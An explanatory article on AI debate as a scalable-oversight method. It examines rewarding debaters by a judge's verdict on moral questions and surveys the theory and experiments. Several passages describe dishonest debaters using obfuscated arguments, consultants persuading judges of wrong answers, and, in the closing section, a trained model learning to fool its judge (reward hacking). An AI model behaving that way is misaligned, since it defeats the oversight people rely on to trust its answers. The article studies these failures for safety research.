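# Rewarding AI debaters by the judge's final moral verdict

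## What does it mean to reward a debater by the judge's moral verdict?

AI debate is a proposed way of training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. It is part of scalable oversight, the search for ways a weaker supervisor can give accurate feedback to a stronger system. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue about a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. In the simplest version, the debaters' reward depends only on the judge's final verdict. The debater whose answer the judge sides with gains reward, and the other loses the same amount.

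Most experiments with debate have used questions of fact, often reading comprehension, where the experimenters know the right answer. The reward rule doesn't require a known answer, so a developer could give the debaters moral questions and reward them in the same way. For example, a hospital might have promised its last stock of a drug to one patient, who needs all of it. Five other patients then arrive, and the same stock would save all five. May the hospital give it to them? A judge can answer yes or no, and a training algorithm can turn that answer into a reward as easily as it could a verdict on the plot of a short story.

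### The game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its probability of winning.

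Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are given the hospital question. Alice answers that the hospital may give the drug to the five, and Bob answers that it may not. Alice first appeals to the number of lives. Bob replies that the patient turned down treatment elsewhere because of the promise. Alice says everyone assumes such promises lapse in an emergency. Bob denies that this patient assumed so, and the debate reaches its limit. If the judge sides with Bob, Bob wins and Alice loses. The payoff is the same whether Bob's point about the other treatment persuaded the judge, Alice's tone put the judge off, or the judge already thought promises were binding before the debate.

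Neither debater has surveyed the ethics of promising, and Irving and colleagues do not intend them to. A debate follows one path through a very large tree of possible arguments. If both debaters are strong, each will have steered toward the path that suits it best, so the result is some evidence about the whole tree. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues treat whether this is true in a given setting as an empirical question.

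### From verdict to training signal

Debaters are trained by self-play, in which a model debates a copy of itself, so the opponents are always about equally strong. After each verdict, the training program adjusts the model to make moves like the winner's more likely and moves like the loser's less likely. People are too slow to judge all the debates needed for training, so Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict the human verdict, and checking it by showing some debates to both that model and human judges. Most of a debater's reward would then be a prediction of a person's verdict, which on the hospital question is a moral opinion.

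The reward can be binary, such as +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, or it can depend on the judge's confidence. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on debate research at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, gave the example of a judge who is 75% confident in answer A, so that debater A gets a small positive reward and debater B a small negative one. One formula that fits this example is $2p-1$, where $p$ is the probability that the judge finally puts on a debater's answer. It gives +0.5 and −0.5 in Bowman's case, 0 to both debaters at 50–50, and +1 and −1 when the judge is certain.

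Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a fairly small language model, Llama3-8B, in this way. They compared alternative speeches for the same side of a debate, continued the debate to its end from each speech, and measured how confident the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo tuned for the task, was in that side. The reward was the judge's expected confidence, whether or not the side was correct. The model learned to prefer the speech with the higher reward, and to prefer it more strongly when the gap was wider. They also tried the logarithm and the log-odds of the confidence as rewards, but debaters trained on those won only 41% and 42% of the time against debaters trained on the plain confidence.

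In most other experiments, researchers prompt a finished model to win instead of training it on verdicts. The debater's prompt in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is fairly typical. It makes winning the game the primary objective and forbids conceding. A prompted debater only approximates a trained one. These models have usually had other training, some of it for honesty, and many rounds of reward for winning might change them in ways that a prompt does not.

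Once training is over, the debate becomes optional. Irving and colleagues point out that a user can stop after the second step, where the debater states its answer, because a model that has lost many debates by opening with answers it could not defend should have learned to open with answers it can. Bowman would run the whole system with a human judge where reliability matters most, and otherwise use a simulated judge or the debaters on their own. The shortcut matters a good deal for moral questions, because a doctor who asks the trained model about the drug may get only the word "no", which reflects whatever tended to persuade the judges during training.

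### Who picks the sides

The shortcut makes sense only if debaters choose their own answers. They do in the 2018 game, and Irving and colleagues consider this an advantage because no debater is assigned to fool the judge. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a follow-up that asks psychologists and others to study human judges, also allows ties. According to the paper, ties between strong debaters will be common if telling the truth is the winning strategy, because disagreeing with a true statement would lose.

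Letting debaters choose their answers also means that a debater can earn reward by picking the answer this judge is more likely to accept, not only by arguing better. On the hospital question, both debaters might open with yes if the judge is known to count lives. The judge then can't choose between them based on which answer it agrees with, and has to use something else, such as which debater gave better reasons.

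Experimenters mostly assign each debater an answer to defend instead. When the question has a right answer, one debater must therefore argue for a wrong one. This is deliberate in experiments that test whether honesty wins, because two human debaters who chose their own sides might both tell the truth out of habit. Bowman gave a different reason when an audience member asked why debaters should not simply argue for what they believe, as people do in peer review. He replied that we should not assume a language model will pick the side it could best support with evidence.

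However, a debater that is always assigned a side never learns to choose an answer, so it has no opening answer for a developer to use after training. The developer has to use the judge's verdicts instead, either as answers or as labels for training another model. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) study debate as a source of such labels on code and logic problems, and they warn against assuming that their results carry over to fuzzier domains.

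Some designs fall between assigning both debaters their sides and letting both choose. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, introduced "open debate", in which one debater argues for the answer the model would have given anyway and the other is assigned the opposite. They left free choice for both debaters to future work. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, used a half-open design for moral dilemmas. One model picked a side after reading a description of the judge, and its opponent had to take the other.

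To find out what the opponent contributes, researchers compare debate with consultancy, where a single AI argues for one answer and nobody argues back. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced this comparison with human participants in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The judge could question the consultant, who had a 50% chance of defending the correct answer and twice the usual space, so that the judge read as much per round as in a debate. They meant consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training on human approval, in which a rater who cannot tell true from false rewards whatever sounds true. A consultant on the hospital question would be rewarded for getting the judge to say yes (or no, if that was its side), and Bob would not be there to bring up the treatment that the patient turned down. Researchers could not set a 50% chance of defending the correct answer to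 that question, because nobody can certify in advance which side is correct.

### The reward, the instruction and the answer key

It is easy to run together what the debaters earn, what the experimenters ask of the judge, and what the experimenters themselves know.

The reward depends on the judge's verdict, however the judge reaches it, and the developer chooses separately what to ask the judge. Irving and colleagues give the example "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." A developer could instead ask, "Which side do you now agree with?" These two instructions can produce different winners in the same debate. A judge might think Bob's remark about the other treatment was the most useful true thing anyone said, but still believe that the five should get the drug. Bob would then win under the first instruction and Alice under the second. Bowman's judges follow a third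 standard, under which they should stay at 50–50 even if one debater has plainly done the better job, unless that debater has given fully satisfactory reasons for the answer.

The judge's instructions can be strict. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the judge of a mathematical answer must rule solely on whether the original solution is correct and ignore persuasive language. But a judge who tries to ignore persuasive language and fails will still reward debaters for using it.

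The answer key is the list of correct answers, which the experimenters have and the judge lacks. The scoring rules that Michael and colleagues used make its role unusually clear. A debater $i$ scored

$$S_i = \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the judge finally put on that debater's answer. The judge scored

$$S_J = \log_2 p^{*} - 0.05\,t,$$

where $p^{*}$ is the probability that the judge put on the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to prolong the debate. The key appears in the judge's score and nowhere in the debaters'. Say the judge ends at 80% for the wrong answer. The debater who defended it scores about −0.32, while the debater who defended the truth scores about −2.32, and so does the judge, before the small charge for length. (The two debaters' scores do not cancel out, so this is not strictly a zero-sum game. Still, each debater gains only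 by moving the judge toward its own answer.)

Debaters on factual questions are also rewarded by the judge's verdict. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also distinguishes a debater's win rate, which is how often the judge picks its answer, from the judge's accuracy. Only the accuracy requires an answer key to measure. The objection that a moral debater is rewarded for persuading rather than for being right therefore applies to factual debaters as well. In factual experiments, though, researchers can use the key to check afterwards how often the debater who persuaded the judge was right. The key can also help judges improve. Michael and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after every debate so that they could learn from their mistakes, and Bowman plans to train judges extensively on questions that people can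 check before moving them to harder ones.

On moral questions, the reward is the same, but there is no answer key to check the judge's verdict against. Carro and colleagues began with 300 questions, 250 of them scenarios from two collections on moral judgement, and kept the 145 on which every model held its position when the question was reworded. They could compute how often each debater won and rank the debaters by persuasiveness, but they write that "we cannot compute judge accuracy here". Similarly, an experimenter who ran the hospital question a hundred times could report that Bob won seventy debates, but not how many he should have won.

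*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes the same problem in general terms. Debate is for problems with no other source of truth, because a developer could train directly on such a source if it existed. But without one, nobody can measure whether debate gave the correct answer. The paper proposes starting with questions that the experimenters can verify and the judge cannot, then working up toward questions that involve values.

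Irving and colleagues were unsure whether debate would work on complex moral questions. They had built a small game in which two people argue over whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal a single pixel to the judge. In informal play, the honest side usually won. Irving and colleagues conceded that someone could accept this result and remain sceptical about moral questions, and they asked, "will humans be convincible away from initially wrong moral sentiments?" They suggested finding a subject on which people's unaided answers are prone to bias, and testing whether the bias changes as the debate grows from one step to two or three.

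Such a test needs some standard of bias, and a partial one exists for a few questions. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives the example of a study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés and found that the chance of a reply depended on whether the applicant's name sounded white or African American. Nobody knows whether a particular applicant deserved a call, but most people agree that the name should make no difference, so an experimenter could check whether a few steps of debate narrow the gap. It is hard to think of even a partial standard for the hospital question, because people can agree on the drug, the promise and the number of patients and still disagree about what the hospital may do.

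## Why could this reward lead to right answers?

The case for rewarding debaters by the verdict starts from Irving and colleagues' central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, a debater that lies gives its opponent an easy way to win, and the opponent has a strong incentive to use it. The judge then only has to follow the opponent's refutation, which is usually much easier than spotting the lie unaided.

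An equilibrium of the game is a pair of strategies from which neither debater can gain by changing only its own. Irving and colleagues hope that, if the central claim holds, both debaters would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every equilibrium, and self-play would find strategies close to one.

### One path for the whole tree

In their example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. It can't stop as soon as the judge feels sure, because the judge might have felt sure of Bali before remembering the passport, and then of Alaska before hearing about the expedited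 service.

A full case for Bali would cover the beaches, the weather in February and every rival destination. The debaters skip nearly all of this because each uses its turn to make the point it expects to weaken the other's case most. If Alice had a better objection than the passport, she would have used it. So when her best objection fails, the judge has some reason to think her other objections would have failed too. This only works if the debaters are good, because if Alice is weak, she might have missed a flaw that rules out Bali.

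Two rules keep the debate narrow. A debater can win by exposing a flaw in any one of its opponent's arguments, and a debater that changes its answer loses. If Alice argues for Alaska over Bali and then switches to Hawaii, she has conceded that Bali beats Alaska. Penalizing changes of mind would be a poor rule for a seminar, where we want people to learn from each other, but here it makes lying harder. Irving and colleagues saw this effect in a small experiment where two programs revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier. The honest program won 89% of games when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74% when the liar could adapt.

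### The comparison with complexity theory

Irving and colleagues make the argument precise by replacing the judge with a computer program $H$, which outputs 1 for true and 0 for false. The program has to be fast, in the sense that its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the question. Without any debaters, $H$ can only settle questions that it can work out directly. If Alice may supply a hint, $H$ can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, like a sudoku. Adding Bob gives

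$$\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1,$$

which means that there is some statement $x$ Alice can make about the question $q$ such that, for every reply $y$ Bob could give, the judge sides with Alice. If such a statement exists, a perfect Alice will find it and win. If it doesn't, Bob has a winning reply to anything she tries.

Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the front of the formula. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, best play gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play at Go with a limit on the number of moves.

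One of their examples is counting primes. As a very small case, suppose Alice says there are seven primes below 16, when there are really six. The rules require her to give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to seven, so at least one is wrong. She says there are four below 8, which is correct, and three from 8 to 15, where there are really two (11 and 13). Bob picks the upper half. Alice then says there is one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob picks the second group, where the only prime is 13. She says that one of her two primes is 12 or 13 and the other is 14 or 15. Bob picks the second pair, and Alice has to name a prime in it. She names 15, the judge finds that it is divisible by 3, and Bob wins.

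The judge only had to add some small numbers and test one number for primality. Each round halves the range, so a debate about all numbers of up to 100 binary digits would take about 100 rounds, while a direct count would require testing $2^{100}$ numbers. Alice can beat a perfect Bob only by giving the right count at the start, since Bob then has no half with a false count to pick.

Irving and colleagues treat this as an analogy and do not expect trainable models to solve everything in PSPACE. They take from it that a judge's limits need not restrict what models can learn from the judge's verdicts. That is a strong reply to the worry that people can only reward answers they could have found or checked themselves.

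### When the debate is short

The PSPACE result allows the debaters as many turns as they need. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) analyzed what can happen when the number of turns is limited. In their "feature debates", a long list of features describes the world, and the answer to a question depends on some of them. Each argument truthfully reveals one feature. After each debater has made $N$ arguments, the judge estimates the answer, and the debater whose answer is closer to that estimate gets the reward.

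If the answer depends on at most $N$ features, debate leads to the truth, because either debater can reveal all of them without help. With one more relevant feature, the error can be as large as the scale allows. For example, suppose a claim is true only if ten conditions hold. The honest debater must establish all ten, while its opponent only has to avoid helping. A dishonest debater can also stall by revealing something alarming, so that the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal the fact that makes it harmless.

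The results are better when arguments are independent pieces of evidence, as they roughly are when someone weighs the pros and cons of a car. Their strengths then add up on the log-odds scale, where a probability $p$ becomes $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. With best play the judge ends at

$$\ell_{\text{final}} = \ell_0 + E^{+}_N - E^{-}_N,$$

where $\ell_0$ is the judge's prior in log-odds, $E^{+}_N$ is the combined strength of the $N$ strongest arguments for the claim, and $E^{-}_N$ is the same for the arguments against. The remaining error comes from arguments that nobody had time to make, and it is small if those are weak or evenly balanced. Many people would approach the hospital question in this way, by weighing considerations, so this is encouraging. However, Kovařík and Carey assume a judge who starts from the correct prior and updates on each argument correctly. They suggest studying judges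 with a wrong prior as future work.

### Flaws that nobody can find

The original proof also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, which no real system has. In 2020, the researcher Beth Barnes described a problem that can arise without this assumption, now called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can make an argument that both debaters know is flawed, although neither can find the flaw.

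Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate the problem using a large number that is the product of two big primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but he has to guess which, and he will probably pick one she is right about. Lying is easier here than refuting the lie, so the central claim is false for arguments of this kind. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that such arguments arose without prompting in earlier experiments, which suggests that trained debaters might drift toward them.

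One solution, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), is to make Alice write out her complete argument. Bob then points to a single step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks that step. The honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument, so someone could supervise a contract-drafting model by reading a few sentences of each long contract. But this only works for arguments that people could check in full, given enough time.

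This work also gives a good reason to have an opponent. Computer scientists have famous methods that let a weak checker verify the claims of a single powerful machine, but those methods need an exact definition of a correct answer. Human judgement is a black box, meaning that we can get answers from it but can't inspect the rule behind them, and the main theorems behind those methods are false for black boxes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that competition between two debaters makes efficient checking possible again. This argument for debate is especially strong for moral questions, since nobody can write down an exact definition of a right moral answer.

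They also allow for disagreement between people. In one version, Alice gives the probability that a person would accept a step. If Bob challenges it, human raters judge the step, and Alice wins if the share who accept it is close to her figure. Their example is whether a study of caffeine and learning has a clear methodological flaw. If the step were "breaking this promise would be wrong", the same rule would reward Alice for predicting how raters would divide on it.

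Prover-estimator debate again lets Alice break a claim into parts without writing everything out, but Bob now only has to assign a probability to each part. Alice must then pick a probability she thinks is too high or too low and say which. In the factoring case, Bob no longer has to find the bad range. If there are 50 ranges and he can't tell them apart, he gives each a 1 in 50 chance of being the bad one. Alice can't tell them apart either, so she can't show that he is far wrong, and she earns almost nothing.

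This protocol first appeared in 2025, and the July 2026 version corrects an error in its main theorem. The corrected theorem guarantees that an honest Alice can win, but only when her argument is stable, meaning that small errors about the parts can't change the conclusion much. An honest Bob can beat a false argument whether or not it is stable, but only on average over many questions, and his winning strategy may depend on Alice's strategy.

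### The result of October 2026

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes those last two limits for the same class of problems. Its protocol makes honest play a dominant strategy, meaning it is a debater's best choice whatever the opponent does. This holds for each question taken separately.

Suppose that a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on it are sound and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks one at random from the two thirds that she says are supportive, and he has at least a

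$$\frac{1/6}{2/3}=\frac14$$

chance of catching her. But if Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, one error is enough to overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50. The rules therefore let Bob win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

The sensitivity $\rho$ is 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. If every step of Alice's argument has sensitivity at most $\rho$ and the argument is $d$ layers deep, then Bob catches a false claim with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$ each time they run the debate. With $\rho=4$ and three layers, this minimum is 1 in 64, so about 190 runs would give a 95% chance of catching her. Each run ends with one human judgement, whereas checking the whole tree would take 970,299 judgements if every claim has 99 parts.

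The protocol is better suited to a case that rests on many separate considerations, none of them essential, because such a case has low sensitivity. An argument with twenty premises, all of which must be true, has a sensitivity of 20, and Alice may lose with it even if every premise is true. Moral philosophers often write arguments of the second kind. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better than theirs. To do so, a designer might need something like the code that implements a person's judgement, and Li and colleagues doubt that this is possible.

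All these theorems describe what good strategies would achieve, but a developer still has to train debaters to play them. Irving and colleagues worry about a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, until one starts lying again and wins. They hope that debaters close to best play would make honest mistakes rather than try to mislead, but admit that this is far from a solid argument. As a partial safeguard, the 2023 protocol keeps both debaters running after training, and the user trusts Alice's answer only as long as Bob reports no flaw.

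### What every theorem takes for granted

All of these results assume that the judge is right about the small claims where debates end. In the prime-counting game, the judge has to be right about whether 15 is prime. Kovařík and Carey's judge needs the correct prior. In the papers from 2023 onwards, the assumption is part of the definitions. Li and colleagues, for instance, break a problem into smaller and smaller parts and define the correct answer at the lowest level as the one that human judgement gives, so within that framework the judge cannot be wrong about an end point.

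The researchers know that people make mistakes. Irving and colleagues infer that above some level of judging ability, only the debaters' ability limits what debate can achieve, but they don't know whether people reach that level. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate could still work if the judge got a limited share of questions wrong.

This assumption is easy to grant for arithmetic. To see what it involves for a moral question, suppose Alice answers that the hospital may give the promised drug to the five patients. Bob can choose between two objections, and Alice has two possible replies to each. The judge then either accepts her reply (1), in which case she wins, or rejects it (0).

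| Bob's objection | Alice's reply | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Patients will stop trusting the hospital, and more will die later | Trust in hospitals doesn't matter | 0 |
| | The hospital can explain the exception, and patients will understand | 1 |
| The patient turned down treatment elsewhere because of the promise | The patient should have known that the promise might lapse | 0 |
| | Saving five lives justifies wronging one person in this way | $x$ |

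We can work out best play from the end. If Bob raises trust, Alice picks the reply worth 1 and wins. If he raises the treatment that the patient turned down, her better reply is worth $x$. Bob wants the lower of these two values, so the debate is worth

$$\min\{\max(0,1),\ \max(0,x)\}=\min\{1,x\}=x.$$

The other three end points are settled, so the verdict depends only on the judge's moral intuition about whether saving five lives justifies wronging the patient. If the judge thinks it does, then $x=1$ and Alice wins. Otherwise $x=0$ and Bob wins. The formula also works for a judge who is unsure. If Alice's last reply has a 60% chance of persuading the judge, she has a 60% chance of winning.

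The debate can still change the judge's mind. Suppose the judge first opposed Alice over the worry about trust, but thinks five lives are enough to justify the wrong. After a good debate the judge will side with Alice, so she is rewarded despite the judge's first opinion. Her two bad replies also gained her nothing. A debater trained on many such debates should learn to open with "yes" if $x=1$ and "no" if $x=0$, the answer this judge would reach after thinking it through with two very able advisers.

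However, suppose a second judge agrees with the first about everything in the table except $x$. The same debaters, playing equally well, would get the opposite verdict from this judge. Both verdicts are correct by the theorems' standard, because each follows from the end points that its own judge accepts. Li and colleagues' limit on sensitivity does not help either. This tree scores only 2 on their measure, because a false claim by Alice could depend on only two of the four end points, and Bob would know which ones to check. Bob could therefore easily catch Alice if she misreported what the judge would say about $x$, but the judge could still be wrong about $x$.

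So with best play, the debate reaches the verdict that follows from the judge's own end-point judgements. This is very useful when people judge the small claims more reliably than the large one. Some end points in moral debates are factual, such as whether anyone told the patient that the promise might lapse, and a judge can look those up. Others are moral claims that hardly anyone disputes, such as that a patient's trust matters. A judge could be clear about each of these and still be confused by a case with six patients, a promise and a hospital's reputation. Debate could help here in roughly the way it helps with counting primes. It is also useful to someone who only wants to know what their own values imply. An ethics committee that has already decided how to weigh lives against promises could use debate to apply its view consistently to hundreds of cases.

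The result is worth much less when the debate ends on a question as hard as the one it began with. Whether saving five lives justifies breaking a promise that someone relied on is nearly the hospital question again, without the side issues. Alice and Bob could argue about that too, perhaps by comparing it with other promises, but at some point they have to stop at a claim that the judge accepts or rejects unaided. If the judge is wrong about that claim, better debaters will only make the verdict reflect the mistake more reliably.

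## Where answers can be checked, do winning and being right go together?

The theorems apply to strong debaters and a judge who is right about the small claims where debates end. Real debaters miss good arguments and real judges misread them, so researchers have to check verdicts against an answer key to find out how often the winner is right. They also need to know whether verdicts stay reliable as debaters get better at winning, since a verdict-based reward will train them to win.

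### Stories the judge has not read

Michael and colleagues got the first clear result on a realistic task in 2023. Their judges answered questions about science-fiction stories of about 28,000 characters that they had not read. The debaters had the whole story and could reveal short passages, which the software marked as genuine quotations. Twelve of the 19 participants came from New York University's debate team. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 argued in place of humans, the figures were 78% and 80%, too close to show that either format was better.

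So moving from a weak debater to a skilled one raised accuracy in debate and lowered it in consultancy. The judges' mistakes suggest why. In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had failed to make good use of the evidence, which a better debater might have done. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge never got the key passage out of a consultant defending the wrong answer, and a better consultant would presumably hide it more effectively.

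Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with AI debaters whose skill they could adjust. For their strongest debater, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the one it rated most likely to persuade the judge, without using the answer key. The judges, who again had not read the stories, scored as follows.

| | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |
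| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |

They also ran a tournament between 20 debaters. All of them won more often when defending the right answer than the wrong one, and this advantage was larger for the debaters that won more often overall. The judge was right more often when two copies of a strong debater argued against each other than when two copies of a weak one did. More persuasive consultants, however, made the judge less accurate. These results fairly directly support the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least about short stories.

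The 22-point gap between debate and consultancy for AI judges probably overstates the benefit of an opponent, and the 10-point gap for human judges is a better guide. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this line of research, Julian Michael says the AI judge believed consultants about 90% of the time. Half the consultants were defending the wrong answer, so a judge who believed every consultant would be right only 50% of the time.

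Khan's team had only selected among finished arguments, but Arnesen and colleagues then trained debaters on judges' verdicts. The judges again could not see the stories. As the debaters became more skilled, judge accuracy rose in debate but not in consultancy. A 2023 attempt to train debaters had not produced a significant rise in accuracy.

A judge who can't read the story will benefit from almost anything that reveals the relevant passage, so these results might be more about finding evidence than about testing arguments. Kenton and colleagues examined this in 2024 by giving weak judges questions in mathematics, coding and logic, with nothing hidden from them. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller or absent. Even in the story experiments, debate's advantage shrank when the judge could read the text.

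### When a critic helps a judge who can see everything

By 2026, the open question was when debate helps a judge who can see the whole problem. Elasky and colleagues had one model solve a problem and defend its solution. A second copy, the critic, argued for or against the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct, using the problem, the solution and the exchange. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver must infer a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one.

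The comparison was with a form of consultancy in which the model defended its own solution without a critic. This is a tougher baseline than the consultancy of 2023 and 2024 because the model never had to argue for an answer other than its own.

They measured the judges by macro-F1. A judge who accepts every solution will look accurate if most solutions are correct, so macro-F1 scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions and averages the two. The table gives the gain from adding a critic for each pair of models. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking.

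| Debater / judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

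Debate helped three pairs substantially and had no measurable effect on the other two. Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference to two conditions, which were both met in the first three pairs and both unmet in the last two.

One condition is that the critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The critic was always the stronger model, but a model can be much better than another at solving problems and no better at checking solutions. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse at checking than its judge was without any help, so the judge had nothing to gain from its critiques. It also isn't enough for the critic to be better at checking than at solving, because that was true in all five pairs.

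The other condition is that the judge checks what the critic says. If the critic claims that a program fails when the input is an empty list, the judge can work through the program with an empty list and find out. In the two pairs where debate failed, the judges did much less of this checking once a critic had spoken. They tended to report the objection as one party's opinion and then decide without testing it.

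Where debate worked, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected barely changed. If the verdict is used as a reward, reducing wrong acceptances is more useful than reducing wrong rejections, because every wrong solution the judge accepts teaches the model to produce more like it. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In these pairs, between 94% and 99% of verdicts stayed the same after the two sides replied to each other.

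Five pairs is a small sample, and the three that benefited were also the most capable, so the two conditions might partly reflect general ability. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal say in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a post on the same research with a mathematics task added, that debate helps when the weak judge is above a capability threshold. The size of the gains is also uncertain, since a simpler prompt for the judge cut the first pair's gain from 14.0 points to 7.3.

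Another reason for care in applying this to verdict-based reward is that the critic could agree with the solution, and both sides could win the same debate. The study is therefore good evidence that an independent second opinion helps some judges, but weaker evidence about zero-sum debates.

### Accurate verdicts and truthful models

The experiments so far measured how often the judge was right, but a developer who trains on verdicts mainly wants a model whose own answers are right. The judge's verdicts can be accurate without making the model truthful, and the reverse can also happen.

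Let $a$ be the chance that the judge accepts a right answer and $b$ the chance that the judge accepts a wrong one. If a share $s$ of the model's answers are right, then

$$\text{judge accuracy} = s\,a + (1-s)(1-b),$$

while the reward a model can gain by switching from a wrong answer to a right one depends on $a-b$.

A judge that is accurate before training can stop favouring right answers as the model changes. Suppose a judge has $a=0.9$ and $b=0.3$, and the model is right half the time before training, so the judge is 80% accurate. Suppose also that the wrong answers this judge accepts are the ones in a confident, textbook style. Training will reward that style, and the model will come to use it everywhere. If $b$ then climbs to 0.9, a right answer earns no more than a wrong one.

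A judge who has become far too suspicious might have $a=0.3$ and $b=0.1$. If the model is right 90% of the time, this judge's verdicts are only 36% accurate. But a right answer is still three times as likely to earn the reward as a wrong one, so the reward still favors being right. Both kinds of divergence have appeared in training experiments.

### Training Alice against Bob

In August 2026 a team at Google DeepMind published the largest training experiment so far, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, trains a model using rewards given by another AI. Reward hacking means exploiting the judge's errors to get high reward without doing the task well.

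One debater, Alice, solves a competition-style mathematics problem, and the other, Bob, reads her solution and argues against it. One model plays both parts, with different prompts, and learns from both. The judge, a smaller model that stays unchanged throughout, votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes go to Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. Alice can give any answer, but Bob earns reward only from votes against her.

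The researchers compared three versions. In the first, the judge reads only Alice's solution. In the second, Bob adds a critique, and in the third, Alice also replies to Bob. They used the answer key only for measurement, except in one extra run that rewarded Alice directly for correct answers. That run gave a rough upper limit on how well any judge-based method could do.

Alice alone learned to fool the judge. Her reward kept rising, but her accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With Bob in the game, her accuracy rose more slowly, peaked at 74.7% and stayed near there. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate recovered

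$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6}\approx 45\%$$

of what was missing.

They tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a judge who is always right and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth. With $a$, $b$ and $s$ as before, and $q$ for the share of all solutions that the judge accepts, it equals

$$(a-b)\,\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{q(1-q)}}.$$

An example shows why they preferred the coefficient to plain accuracy. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right. A judge who accepts 63 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones is 78% accurate and has a coefficient of 0.44. If Alice learns to persuade this judge to accept almost everything, it might accept 69 of the right ones and 28 of the wrong ones. Accuracy drops only to 71%, but the coefficient drops to 0.14, because the judge now hardly distinguishes right solutions from wrong ones. In the real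 experiment, the coefficient fell steadily when Alice trained alone and held up much longer when she trained against Bob.

The two-point difference at the peak is modest, and the researchers say the lasting accuracy matters more. A method that stays near its best is especially useful on questions without an answer key, because a developer could not see the peak and so would not know when to stop.

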